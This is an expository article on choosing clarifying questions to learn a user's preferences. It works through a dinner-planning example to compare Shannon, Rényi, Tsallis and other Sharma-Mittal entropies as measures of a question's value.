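# Choosing clarifying questions to learn human preferences: which measure of information to use

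## How a system learns preferences by asking

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what a person wants by asking. Recommendation services, household robots and conversational assistants all have to act for people whose wishes they know only in part. Most people will answer only a few questions, so these systems need a rule for choosing what to ask. The usual rule, which comes from information theory, is to ask the question whose answer should leave the least uncertainty about what the person wants. To apply it, a designer has to specify what the person might want, predict how someone with each of those wants would answer, and choose a measure of uncertainty.

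### Hypotheses, answers and updating

For example, an assistant might be planning dinner for a user it does not know well. It has three preference hypotheses: the user cares most about speed, health or novelty. Before asking anything, it gives speed a probability of 0.5, health 0.3 and novelty 0.2. These probabilities are called the prior. The assistant may ask one question.

It could offer a choice between two dishes, an omelette that takes ten minutes (A) and a lentil stew that takes an hour (B). To learn anything from the reply it needs an answer model, which gives the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. The standard one for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Each option has a utility u, a number for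 how much the person values it, and

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Suppose a user who cares about speed values the omelette 2 units above the stew, a user who cares about health values the stew 2 units above the omelette, and a user who wants novelty values both equally. Under the model, they choose the omelette with probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50, respectively.

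When the user answers, the system uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the answer. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, then divides the products by their total so that they sum to one.

| Preference hypothesis | Prior | Probability of choosing the omelette | Prior × probability | Posterior after "omelette" | Posterior after "stew" |
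|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.440 | 0.764 | 0.141 |
| Health | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.623 |
| Novelty | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.174 | 0.236 |

The products sum to 0.576, which is the overall probability that the user will choose the omelette.

### Noise in the answers

Choosing the omelette makes the health hypothesis unlikely but does not eliminate it, because the logistic formula never gives any answer a probability of zero. The formula is designed this way to allow for mistakes. If the assistant treated every reply as error-free, one careless answer could rule out the true hypothesis, and no later answer could restore it.

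People do contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it only slightly better. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the logistic curve, on which near-ties produce near-random answers. The overall rate also gives a rough estimate of the noise. If a person picks the favoured option with probability p on each occasion, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement corresponds to p = 0.8. The formula converts that to a utility gap of about 1.4, compared with 2 in the dinner example.

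Fang and colleagues explain that the logistic formula can be derived by adding a random disturbance to each option's utility and assuming the person chooses the option with the larger total. The disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and represent mood, inattention and anything else the model leaves out. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses normally distributed disturbances instead, which give a curve much like the logistic one.

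Both versions treat inconsistency as random, but some of it is not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a random-noise model can represent. They object that the model cannot distinguish this person from someone who has no opinion and answers to be cooperative, or from someone whose answers follow the wording or order of the options. In two sets of chatbot output ratings, they found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If the dinner assistant always lists the omelette first, and users tend to pick whatever comes first, Bayes' rule will count that habit as evidence for the speed hypothesis, and asking more questions will strengthen the error.

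The model also assumes that a person's preferences fit on a single scale. No assignment of utilities fits a user who prefers omelette to stew, stew to curry and curry to omelette.

### Entropy and its expected reduction

An entropy is a number computed from a probability distribution that expresses how uncertain it is. Crupi, Nelson and colleagues, in *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition*, ask little of it beyond dependence on the probabilities alone. No distribution may score above the uniform one, in which every hypothesis is equally likely. None may score below a distribution that makes one hypothesis certain, and the uniform score must exceed the certain one. Many formulas meet these conditions. Shannon's is

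H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the hypotheses and the unit is the bit. For three hypotheses it runs from 0, when one of them is certain, to 1.585, when all three are equally likely. The dinner prior scores 1.485, so the assistant starts out close to maximally uncertain.

A good question brings the entropy down, but the assistant has to choose the question before it knows the answer. It therefore averages over the possible answers a, weighting each by its probability:

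expected entropy reduction = ent(prior) − Σ P(a) × ent(posterior after a)

Here "ent" can be any entropy. With Shannon entropy, the quantity is called expected information gain, and it equals the mutual information between the answer and the hypothesis.

For the omelette question, the posterior has an entropy of 0.984 bits if the answer is "omelette" and 1.315 bits if it is "stew". These answers have probabilities of 0.576 and 0.424, so the expected entropy after the answer is 1.124 bits. The expected information gain is 1.485 − 1.124, or about 0.36 bits.

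The averaging matters because a single answer can leave the system less certain than before. In an example from Crupi and colleagues, an answer changes the probabilities of two hypotheses from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, which raises Shannon entropy from 0.47 to 0.97 bits. Such an answer is still useful, because the earlier confidence may have been misplaced. Shannon entropy never rises when averaged over all the answers to a question.

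Because mutual information is symmetric, the same score also equals the uncertainty about the user's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the hypothesis were known. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game of Twenty Questions, in which a player has to identify a famous person. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who the person was, so it scores 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, but knowing that the person is, say, Barack Obama hardly helps to predict the answer, so 0.88 bits remain and the question scores 0.01. A system that always asked the question whose answer it was least able to predict would waste turns on questions like this. The omelette question has a milder form of the same problem, because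 a user looking for novelty would in effect answer it at random.

### Questions in words and comparisons of outcomes

A system can ask a user to compare two outcomes, such as an omelette and a stew, or it can ask a clarifying question about the preference itself, such as "Are you short of time tonight?" In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to ask general questions before specific ones, for example asking about a user's favourite genre before asking whether they like a particular artist.

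The main practical difference between comparisons and questions in words is where the answer probabilities come from. For a comparison, the utilities determine them. For a question in words, the designer must estimate them or, as Choudhury and colleagues do, take them from a language model. Comparisons also avoid asking people for scores, which they cannot reliably give to a robot's movement, as Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. A question in words can ask directly about the point on which the hypotheses differ, but people may interpret it differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding.

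Suppose the dinner assistant could ask, "Are you short of time tonight?" A user who cares most about speed would say yes with probability 0.9, and each of the other two users would say yes with probability 0.1. This question scores 0.53 bits, compared with 0.36 for the question about the omelette and the stew, so under the usual rule the assistant should ask it.

### The greedy loop

If the assistant may ask more than one question, it repeats the procedure. It scores every candidate question with an acquisition function, a formula for ranking questions, which is usually expected information gain. It asks the highest-scoring question, updates on the answer, and scores the remaining candidates again using the posterior as the new prior. It stops when it reaches the question limit, when one hypothesis is probable enough, or when no remaining question is worth the user's time.

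A third candidate shows why the scores need recomputing. Let a user in search of novelty say yes to "Would you like a dish you have never had?" with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.1. Assume too that, for a given hypothesis, the answer to one question has no bearing on the answer to another. The expected information gains, in bits, are then:

| Candidate question | At the start | After "yes, short of time" | After "no, not short of time" |
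|---|---|---|---|
| Are you short of time tonight? | 0.53 | asked | asked |
| Omelette or stew? | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Would you like a dish you have never had? | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

If the user answers yes, the speed hypothesis has a probability of 0.90 and little remains to learn, so the assistant might as well start cooking. If the user answers no, health has a probability of 0.54 and novelty 0.36. The question about unfamiliar dishes was no better than the omelette question at the start, but it is now clearly the best one to ask.

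Larger systems use the same loop. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, apply it to ranking student essays. A teacher sees two essays and picks the better one. Fifty essays make 1,225 possible pairs, too many to judge, so the system keeps a probability distribution over the quality of each essay and uses it to select the next pair. In their simulations, an entropy score recovered the true ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, a different score produced better rankings. It favors pairs expected to spread the essays' estimated qualities apart relative to the remaining uncertainty.

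The loop is greedy. At each step, the system picks the question that looks best now and ignores what that question would make possible later. Planning the whole sequence would be better in principle, but Biyik and colleagues note that finding the optimal queries is NP-hard, which makes an exact solution impractical for all but small problems.

How close a greedy search comes to the best possible plan depends on the noise. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, give a bound for the noise-free case, where the true hypothesis fixes every answer. A greedy search that eliminates as much probability as it can at each step then needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible plan, where p is the smallest prior probability. With the dinner prior, this factor is 2.6. For noise-free yes-or-no questions, maximizing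 expected information gain leads to the same choices.

The guarantee no longer holds when answers can be mistaken. Golovin and colleagues represent this noise by making a copy of each hypothesis for every pattern of mistaken answers, and a greedy search can waste questions telling the copies apart. In their simplest bad case, there are n equally likely possibilities and the goal is only to learn whether the last one is true. One well-chosen question would settle it, but the greedy search may take n/2 questions on average. These worst cases are constructed to be difficult, and Biyik and colleagues report that greedy selection works well in practice. However, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which systems trained to plan ahead chose better than greedy ones.

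### Where the rule comes from, and why Shannon

The rule is older than machine learning. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by the Shannon information it is expected to provide, when the goal is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Researchers in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system selects its own training data, later adopted the rule, and Houlsby and colleagues extended it to pairwise preferences.

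The dinner assistant's position differs slightly from Lindley's because it asks questions in order to cook something. It could instead score a question by its value of information, which is the expected improvement in the meal. Houlsby and colleagues defend the information measure on practical grounds: the decision may be unknown when the questions are asked, and its losses may be hard to compute or even to state. These are fair reasons to measure uncertainty instead of outcomes, but they don't favor Shannon's entropy over others, and every step of the loop would run just as well with a different one.

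The choice of entropy can change which distribution counts as more uncertain, even with only three hypotheses. Crupi and colleagues compare a distribution of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 with one of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Shannon entropy ranks the second as slightly more uncertain, at 1.18 bits against 1.12. The probability that the best single guess is wrong, which also qualifies as an entropy, ranks the first as more uncertain, at 0.51 against 0.30. Shannon's formula follows from a set of plausible axioms, but Crupi and colleagues point out that several of its rivals follow from axioms of their own, and that Shannon himself placed "the real justification" of such measures in their use. This leaves open whether Shannon entropy is the right measure for a system that must learn what one person wants from a handful of unreliable answers.

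## The Sharma-Mittal family of entropies

Which of two states of belief about a user counts as more uncertain can depend on the entropy used. Crupi and colleagues give an example with two distributions, applied here to the dinner assistant. In the first, speed and health each have probability 0.49 and novelty has 0.02. In the second, speed is the clear favourite at 0.70, and health and novelty have 0.15 each. They also review four influential entropies, each of which can be applied to both distributions.

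### Four entropies

Hartley entropy, introduced in 1928, is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses with nonzero probability. Both states of belief contain three such hypotheses, so their Hartley entropies are equal. They would still be equal if novelty had a probability of one in a million.

Shannon entropy, from 1948, is an average of surprise. Finding out that a hypothesis with probability p is true brings a surprise of ln(1/p), and the entropy weights each surprise by p. In the near-tie, novelty would bring a surprise of 3.91, against 0.71 for speed or health. (With natural logarithms, which are standard for the wider family, a score is 0.693 times its value in bits.)

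Quadratic entropy, which goes back to Corrado Gini in 1912, is also an average of surprise, but with surprise defined as 1 − p. Since this cannot exceed 1, the surprise for novelty in the near-tie is 0.98, less than twice the 0.51 for speed or health. Quadratic entropy is also the chance of error for someone who guesses at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Error entropy is the probability of being wrong if you always guess the most likely hypothesis. It depends only on that hypothesis's probability.

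| Entropy | Formula | Near-tie | Clear favourite | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley | ln(number of hypotheses with p > 0) | 1.099 | 1.099 | Equal |
| Shannon | Σ p ln(1/p) | 0.777 | 0.819 | Clear favourite |
| Quadratic | 1 − Σ p² | 0.519 | 0.465 | Near-tie |
| Error | 1 − max p | 0.510 | 0.300 | Near-tie |

The rankings differ because the entropies give different weight to unlikely hypotheses. In the clear-favourite state, health and novelty together account for 0.569 of the Shannon score of 0.819. Error entropy reflects only that the best guess would be right 70% of the time instead of 49%.

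### One formula for all four

In 1975 B. D. Sharma and D. P. Mittal published a formula that contains all four entropies:

ent = (1/(t − 1)) × [1 − (Σ p^r)^((t − 1)/(r − 1))]

The parameter r is the order and t is the degree, and both are nonnegative. The formula would divide by zero when r or t equals 1, so its value there is the limit as that parameter approaches 1.

- Quadratic entropy is the case r = t = 2. The exponent and the factor in front both become 1, which leaves 1 − Σ p².
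- Hartley entropy has r = 0 and t = 1. Every live hypothesis contributes p⁰ = 1, so the sum is the number n of live hypotheses. The formula becomes (1 − n^(1 − t))/(t − 1), which tends to ln n as t approaches 1.
- Shannon entropy has r = t = 1. Whenever r = t the formula reduces to (1 − Σ p^t)/(t − 1), which tends to Σ p ln(1/p).
- Error entropy has t = 2 and an order that grows without limit. The formula is then 1 − (Σ p^r)^(1/(r − 1)), in which the largest probability swamps the rest. For the clear favourite it gives 0.327 at order 10, 0.3025 at order 100 and 0.30 in the limit.

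The formula is easier to grasp in two steps. The order turns the distribution into an effective number of hypotheses, N, and the degree turns N into a score:

N = (Σ p^r)^(1/(1 − r))

ent = (1 − N^(1 − t))/(t − 1)

If n hypotheses are equally likely, N equals n at every order, but if some are more likely than others, N is smaller than n at every order above 0. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (Ferro, Pos and Somazzi, 2025) explains that ecologists use the same quantity to measure diversity, where N is the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the sampled community.

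N is also an average of 1/p, with each hypothesis weighted by its own probability, and the order decides which kind of average.

| Order | Type of average of 1/p | N for the near-tie | N for the clear favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arithmetic mean | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 2.18 | 2.27 |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 2.08 | 1.87 |
| Infinite | Minimum | 2.04 | 1.43 |

The degree then sets the scale. At degree 0 the score is N − 1, the effective number of rivals to the true hypothesis. At degree 1 it is ln N, and at degree 2 it is 1 − 1/N. Under certainty, N = 1 and the score is 0 at every degree. *A Unified Model of Entropy and the Value of Information* (Nelson, Crupi and colleagues, 2017) makes the same division by describing entropy as expected surprise, where the degree defines surprise and the order defines the expectation.

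Several older one-parameter families are lines in the plane of order and degree.

| Family | Position | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi (1961) | t = 1 | ln(Σ p^r)/(1 − r) |
| Tsallis (1988) | t = r | (1 − Σ p^t)/(t − 1) |
| Arimoto (1971) | t = 2 − 1/r | (r/(r − 1)) × [1 − (Σ p^r)^(1/r)] |

In 2005, Masi's *A step beyond Tsallis and Rényi entropies* showed how the Sharma-Mittal formula joins the Rényi and Tsallis families. Rényi changed only the average in Shannon's entropy, from an ordinary one to an exponential one, while Tsallis changed only the logarithm, replacing it with a power function. Neither family contains the other, and allowing both changes at once gives the Sharma-Mittal entropy.

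All three lines pass through Shannon entropy at r = t = 1. Hartley entropy is on the Rényi line at order 0, Quadratic entropy is on the Tsallis line, and the Arimoto curve approaches Error entropy as the order increases.

### What the order does

The order controls how far the entropy discounts unlikely hypotheses. At order 0, every hypothesis with nonzero probability counts the same. As the order rises, likelier hypotheses count for increasingly more, until at infinite order only the likeliest matters. At orders between 0 and about 1.26, the clear favourite is more uncertain than the near-tie because of its two hypotheses at 0.15. At higher orders, it is less uncertain because speed has a large lead.

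Some pairs of distributions keep the same order under every entropy in the family. This happens when the probabilities in each distribution are sorted from largest to smallest and one distribution's running totals never exceed the other's. Mathematicians then say that the second distribution majorizes the first, which makes precise the idea that the first is more spread out. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Sharma-Mittal Entropy is Subadditive and Supermodular on the Majorization Lattice*, prove that the more spread-out distribution scores at least as high on every entropy in the family. Neither the near-tie nor the clear favourite majorizes the other, because the near-tie's totals are 0.49, 0.98 and 1 and the clear favourite's are 0.70, 0.85 and 1, so the near-tie's first total is lower but its second is higher. With only two hypotheses, one distribution always majorizes the other, so entropies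 in the family can disagree about the order only when there are at least three.

Under an order-0 entropy, a question has value only if one of its answers could eliminate a hypothesis completely. Crupi and colleagues compare this to Karl Popper's view that evidence counts when it falsifies. They suggest that a low order might suit the early stages of an inquiry, when there are many hypotheses to eliminate. But the Bradley–Terry model never gives any answer a probability of zero, so no answer can eliminate a hypothesis. An assistant that combined this model with Hartley entropy would score every comparison at zero and have no basis for choosing between them.

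At order 0, the score also jumps when a hypothesis's probability reaches 0. Lowering the probability from 0.3 to 0.000001 doesn't change the score, but lowering it from 0.000001 to 0 does, because one fewer hypothesis remains possible.

At the other extreme, a question reduces error entropy on average only if some answer would change the best guess. Suppose speed is the clear favourite at 0.70, and the assistant asks a question that will leave it in the lead whatever the reply. One reply might raise speed to 0.90 and the other lower it to 0.50, but the average chance that the best guess is right remains 0.70. The question therefore scores zero, even though the reply could show the assistant whether it needs to ask another question.

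### What the degree does

At any degree, the score rises with N, so the degree never changes which of two distributions is more uncertain. Bruno and Vaccaro make this point by writing each Sharma-Mittal entropy as an increasing function of the Rényi entropy of the same order.

The score of a question is different, because it averages differences between entropies. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another changes those differences. Crupi and colleagues illustrate this with a card drawn from a standard deck of 52. Learning the card's suit reduces four equally likely possibilities to one for a player who only needs the suit, and 52 to 13 for a player who needs the exact card. All these distributions are uniform, so the order has no effect, and how much the answer is worth to one player compared with the other depends only on the degree.

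| Degree | Value when the goal is the suit | Value when the goal is the exact card |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 52 − 13 = 39 |
| 1 | ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.386 | ln 52 − ln 13 = 1.386 |
| 2 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.750 | 1/13 − 1/52 = 0.058 |

At degree 1, which includes Shannon entropy, the answer has the same value to both players because it divides the number of possibilities by four for both. At degree 2, it is worth 13 times as much to the player whose problem it solves. At degree 0, it is worth 13 times as much to the other player, because it eliminates 39 cards for that player and three suits for the first. In general, at degree t, its value to the player whose problem it solves is 13^(t − 1) times its value to the other.

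Behind these numbers is a rule for combining independent uncertainties, which Masi gives for the whole family. If A and B are independent, then

ent(A and B) = ent(A) + ent(B) + (1 − t) × ent(A) × ent(B)

For the deck at degree 2, the entropy of the suit is 0.750 and that of the face value is 0.923. The entropy of the whole card is their sum, 1.673, minus their product, 0.692, which gives 0.981. That product is the difference between the two values in the bottom row of the table. At degree 1 the product term vanishes, so independent uncertainties add up.

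The degree can also reverse the ranking of two questions that serve the same goal. Suppose the goal is to identify the exact card, and the player may ask either "Is it red?" or "Is it the ace of spades?" At degree 1, the colour question scores 0.693 and the ace question 0.095. At degree 2, both score 1/52. At degree 3, the ace question scores about 17 times as much as the colour question, because only the ace question could identify the card at once.

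High degrees make this preference for certainty extreme. With Tsallis entropy of degree 30, a distribution of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 over three hypotheses still has about 96% of the maximum entropy. This falls to 26% when the most likely hypothesis has probability 0.99, and to 3% at 0.999. An assistant using this entropy would treat a reply that took it from complete ignorance to 90% confidence as almost worthless.

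### Three properties of a question's score

The whole family shares two properties that matter to a system asking questions, and part of it has a third.

The value of asking two questions in succession equals the value of the first plus the expected value of the second once the first has been answered. The first score subtracts the expected entropy remaining after the first answer and the second adds it back, so the total is the entropy at the start minus the expected entropy at the end. In the dinner example, "Are you short of time tonight?" scores 0.53 bits. "Would you like a dish you have never had?" then scores 0.09 or 0.49 bits depending on the reply, which averages 0.29 because the two replies are equally likely. Together the questions are worth 0.82 bits, in whichever order the assistant asks them. Their separate scores at the start, 0.53 and 0.36, add up to 0.89, which is more than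 0.82 because the two answers give some of the same information.

Irrelevant questions score zero, because if the answer is independent of what the user wants, or if only one answer is possible, the posterior equals the prior and no entropy in the family changes. Crupi and colleagues give the example of the raven in Edgar Allan Poe's poem, which can only answer "Nevermore".

Under some entropies in the Sharma-Mittal family, a question can have negative value, which ranks it below an irrelevant question, even though a system can always ignore the answer. This can happen only if the entropy is not concave. An entropy is concave if a mixture of two distributions always has at least the average of their entropies, weighted as in the mixture. The prior is a mixture of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the answers. A concave entropy is therefore at least as high for the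 prior as it is on average for the posteriors, so the expected reduction cannot be negative. If the entropy is not concave, some mixture has lower entropy than its parts do on average, and a question whose answers split that mixture into those parts has negative value.

A Sharma-Mittal entropy is concave exactly when

t ≥ 2 − 1/r

The Arimoto curve is the boundary of this condition. Hartley, Shannon, Quadratic and Error entropy all meet the condition. So does every Tsallis entropy of positive order, because with t = r the condition rearranges to (r − 1)² ≥ 0. The Rényi entropies have t = 1, which reduces the condition to r ≤ 1, so a question can have a negative value under any Rényi entropy of order above 1.

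Suppose a user has 20 possible favourite dishes. One has a probability of 0.525 and each of the other 19 has 0.025. A question has two equally likely answers: "yes" identifies the leading dish for certain, and "no" leaves all 20 equally likely. Rényi entropy of order 2 starts at 1.25. It falls to 0 after "yes" and rises to ln 20, or 3.00, after "no". The average afterwards is 1.50, so the question's score, the average reduction in entropy, is −0.25. With Shannon entropy, the same question scores +0.59. Order 2 gives the 19 minor dishes very little weight at the start, so it understates the assistant's initial uncertainty. The rise after "no" is then large, because Rényi entropy is logarithmic and has no upper limit as the number of equally likely dishes grows. When the order and degree are both 2, entropy cannot exceed 1, which limits the rise, and the question scores +0.24.

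Crupi and colleagues do not require concavity in their definition of entropy, and they note that writers on biological diversity have disagreed about whether to require it. For choosing questions, though, it is hard to defend leaving concavity out. A system with a non-concave score might prefer asking about the weather to asking about the meal, and it could even give something up to avoid being told an answer.

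Rubboli, Haapasalo and Tomamichel (2026), in *A complete characterisation of conditional entropies*, show that the problem comes from the combination of entropy and averaging rule. With an ordinary average of Rényi entropies over the answers, only orders from 0 to 1 guarantee that no question gets a negative score. They have also formalised this result in the proof checker Lean. Other averaging rules extend the guarantee to higher orders. Arimoto's rule, for instance, averages (Σ p^r)^(1/r) over the answers and then takes the logarithm. In the example with 20 dishes, this quantity is 1 after "yes" and 0.224 after "no". The average is 0.612, which converts to an entropy of 0.98, so the question now scores +0.26.

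Taking the logarithm last cannot change which question ranks best, so Arimoto's rule ranks questions exactly as the Arimoto entropy of the same order does with ordinary averaging. Hayashi's rule, which averages Σ p^r itself, likewise gives the same ranking as the Tsallis entropy. Changing how a system averages Rényi entropies therefore has the same effect as changing the degree.

### Do axioms single out Shannon entropy?

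The best-known argument for Shannon entropy is that it is the only measure, up to a choice of unit, that satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (Somazzi and Garlaschelli, 2025) gives the standard list, the four Shannon–Khinchin axioms. Entropy must vary continuously with the probabilities, be highest for the uniform distribution, and stay the same when an impossible hypothesis is added. It must also obey a chain rule: the uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about one of them plus the average uncertainty that remains about the other once the first is known.

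Quadratic entropy satisfies every axiom except the chain rule, so only the chain rule excludes it. In the card example, the chain rule says that the uncertainty about the card equals the uncertainty about the suit plus the average uncertainty that remains once the suit is known, so learning the suit must be worth the same to both players. A designer who thinks an answer should be worth more when it removes all the remaining uncertainty therefore rejects the chain rule.

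Different chain rules lead to different entropies. According to *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), keeping the sum but changing how the remaining uncertainty is averaged gives Rényi entropy. A version that changes both the sum and the average gives Tsallis entropy, again uniquely. *Cohomological Aspects of Entanglement Entropy* (2026) gives a similar result for what it calls the fundamental equation of information theory. This equation requires the total uncertainty among three outcomes to be the same whichever outcome is checked first. The uncertainty left after the first check is weighted by the probability that a second check is needed, with that probability raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 1, the only solution is Shannon entropy, and any other positive exponent gives Tsallis entropy.

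These results support the reply from Crupi and colleagues that rival entropies have axioms too, so having axioms does not set Shannon entropy apart. The rival axioms may still be less plausible, and Shannon's defenders can argue that the ordinary average, weighted by plain probabilities, is the obvious one to use.

A newer derivation gives them a stronger case because it doesn't assume a chain rule. In *Lossless Source Coding with Marginal Distribution Constraint*, Li, Chen and Asoodeh (2026) start from three conditions: entropy must not rise when distinct outcomes are merged, the entropies of independent variables must add up, and the joint entropy of any two variables must be at most twice the larger of their separate entropies. Only weighted sums of Shannon and Hartley entropy meet all three. Requiring a coin's entropy to shrink to zero as one side becomes certain removes Hartley entropy,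 and fixing the unit leaves only Shannon entropy. *All you need is log* (2026) describes an older theorem with the same result, which uses the stricter condition that the joint entropy never exceed the sum of the separate entropies.

The limit on joint entropy is crucial here, because without it all weighted averages of Rényi entropies qualify. Rubboli and colleagues drop the limit and require only that entropy be additive for independent variables, stay the same when outcomes are relabelled, and never decrease under mixing.

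A two-course dinner shows what the limit excludes. Suppose a user wants their usual dish for exactly one course and one of 50 alternatives for the other, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. For either course alone, the usual dish is the best guess and is right half the time. For the whole dinner, any guess is right at most once in 100. Rényi entropy of infinite order, which depends only on the best guess, is 0.69 for each course and 4.61 for both. This is far more than twice 0.69, so Li and colleagues' condition rules the measure out. Yet the measure describes this task accurately, because an assistant that must get the whole dinner right is much less likely to succeed than one that must get only one course right.

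Another well-known derivation proves less than it seemed to. John Shore and Rodney Johnson asked which entropy one should maximise to choose a probability distribution consistently when only a few facts about it are known, and concluded that it had to be Shannon's. Somazzi and Garlaschelli report that Jos Uffink later found a hidden assumption in the proof, that if separate facts are known about two systems, the systems must be independent. Ferro and colleagues call this strong system independence, and point out that having no information about a connection is different from knowing that there is none. Without the assumption, any increasing function of N can be maximised consistently, for any fixed order above 0. This admits every Sharma-Mittal entropy of positive order. Axioms of this kind also can't determine the degree, because all increasing functions of N reach their maximum at the same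 distribution.

Somazzi and Garlaschelli add a requirement that does fix the degree. They argue that all entropies in a family should give a uniform distribution the same score, since such a distribution contains no evidence about which parameter is right. In the Sharma-Mittal family, n equally likely hypotheses have N = n at every order, so only the degree can affect their score. A family that includes Shannon entropy must then keep the degree at 1, which leaves the Rényi entropies and excludes Tsallis's. The axiom is meant for estimating the parameter from data. It would be a poor guide to choosing questions with ordinary averaging, since it allows Rényi entropies of order above 1, which can penalise a useful answer, and excludes the Tsallis entropies, which never do.

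Other properties first proved for Shannon entropy also hold for many Sharma-Mittal entropies. For any two distributions, there is a most concentrated one among those at least as spread out as both. For the near-tie and the clear favourite, this distribution has probabilities 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15. Earlier work showed that its Shannon entropy never exceeds the sum of the two original distributions' entropies, and Bruno and Vaccaro prove the same for every Sharma-Mittal entropy of degree 1 or more. A related inequality holds when the degree is no higher than the order, but fails at order 2 and degree 3.

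Shannon thought a measure should be justified by its use, and he called the uniqueness theorem and its assumptions "in no way necessary for the present theory" (quoted in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, 2026). He had coding in mind, but a parallel argument supports using his measure to choose questions. If a system can ask any yes-or-no question, always receives correct answers and continues until it is certain, the minimum average number of questions is within one of the Shannon entropy in bits. Identifying a playing card takes about 5.7 bits. Learning its suit removes two of them, whether the player needs only those two or all 5.7. For such a system, the chain rule reflects a real saving in questions.

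The dinner assistant meets none of these conditions. It has a few fixed questions, its user makes mistakes, and it has to start cooking after one or two replies. The quality of the meal depends on what the assistant believes at that point, not on how many more questions it would have needed to reach certainty.

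## When the measures choose different questions

Suppose the dinner assistant has learned a little about its user and now assigns probabilities of 0.50 to speed, 0.18 to health and 0.32 to novelty. It has time to ask one of two questions. The probabilities come from an example that Crupi and colleagues constructed for three abstract hypotheses; the dinner details are new.

Question E offers a choice between a quick, familiar dish and a slow, unfamiliar one. The probability of choosing the quick dish is 0.90 for users who care most about speed, 0.69 for those who care most about health, and 0.37 for those who want novelty. Question F is "Which matters more to you, health or novelty?" Users who care most about health always answer "health", and those who want novelty always answer "novelty". Users who care most about speed have no strong view, and 36% of them answer "health".

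| Question | Answer | Probability of answer | Speed | Health | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Quick dish | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| E | Slow dish | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| F | "Health" | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| F | "Novelty" | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Shannon entropy, in natural logarithms, is 1.020 at the start. It falls to 0.890 after either answer to E and to 0.693 after either answer to F, so E scores 0.130 and F scores 0.327. Error entropy starts at 0.50. It falls to 0.35 after E but stays at 0.50 after F, so E scores 0.15 and F scores 0. An assistant using Shannon entropy should ask F, and one using Error entropy should ask E.

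The chain rule explains F's Shannon score. The initial Shannon entropy of 1.020 is the sum of 0.693 for whether the user cares most about speed and 0.327 for which of the other two options they care most about if not. F settles the second question and reveals nothing about the first. F doesn't reduce error entropy, because speed is still as good a guess as any and is still right only half the time. E eliminates no hypotheses, but either answer leaves one of them with probability 0.65.

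If the assistant has to start cooking after one reply, its best guess will be right 65% of the time after E and 50% after F. If it can then ask any one yes-or-no question and get an error-free answer, it will be certain after F but only 83% likely to be right after E. Which ranking is better therefore depends on what the assistant will do with the answer.

The degree makes no difference in this example. The two answers to E leave the same three probabilities, assigned to different hypotheses, and the same is true of F. Both answers to a question therefore leave the same effective number of hypotheses, N, and the better question is the one that leaves the smaller N. After F, N is 2 at every order. After E, it is 2.43 at order 1, 2.07 at order 2 and 1.54 at infinite order. The ranking switches at an order of about 2.3. Quadratic entropy has order 2, so it still favors F, but only narrowly,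 with a reduction of 0.115 compared with 0.099 for E.

### Searching for disagreements

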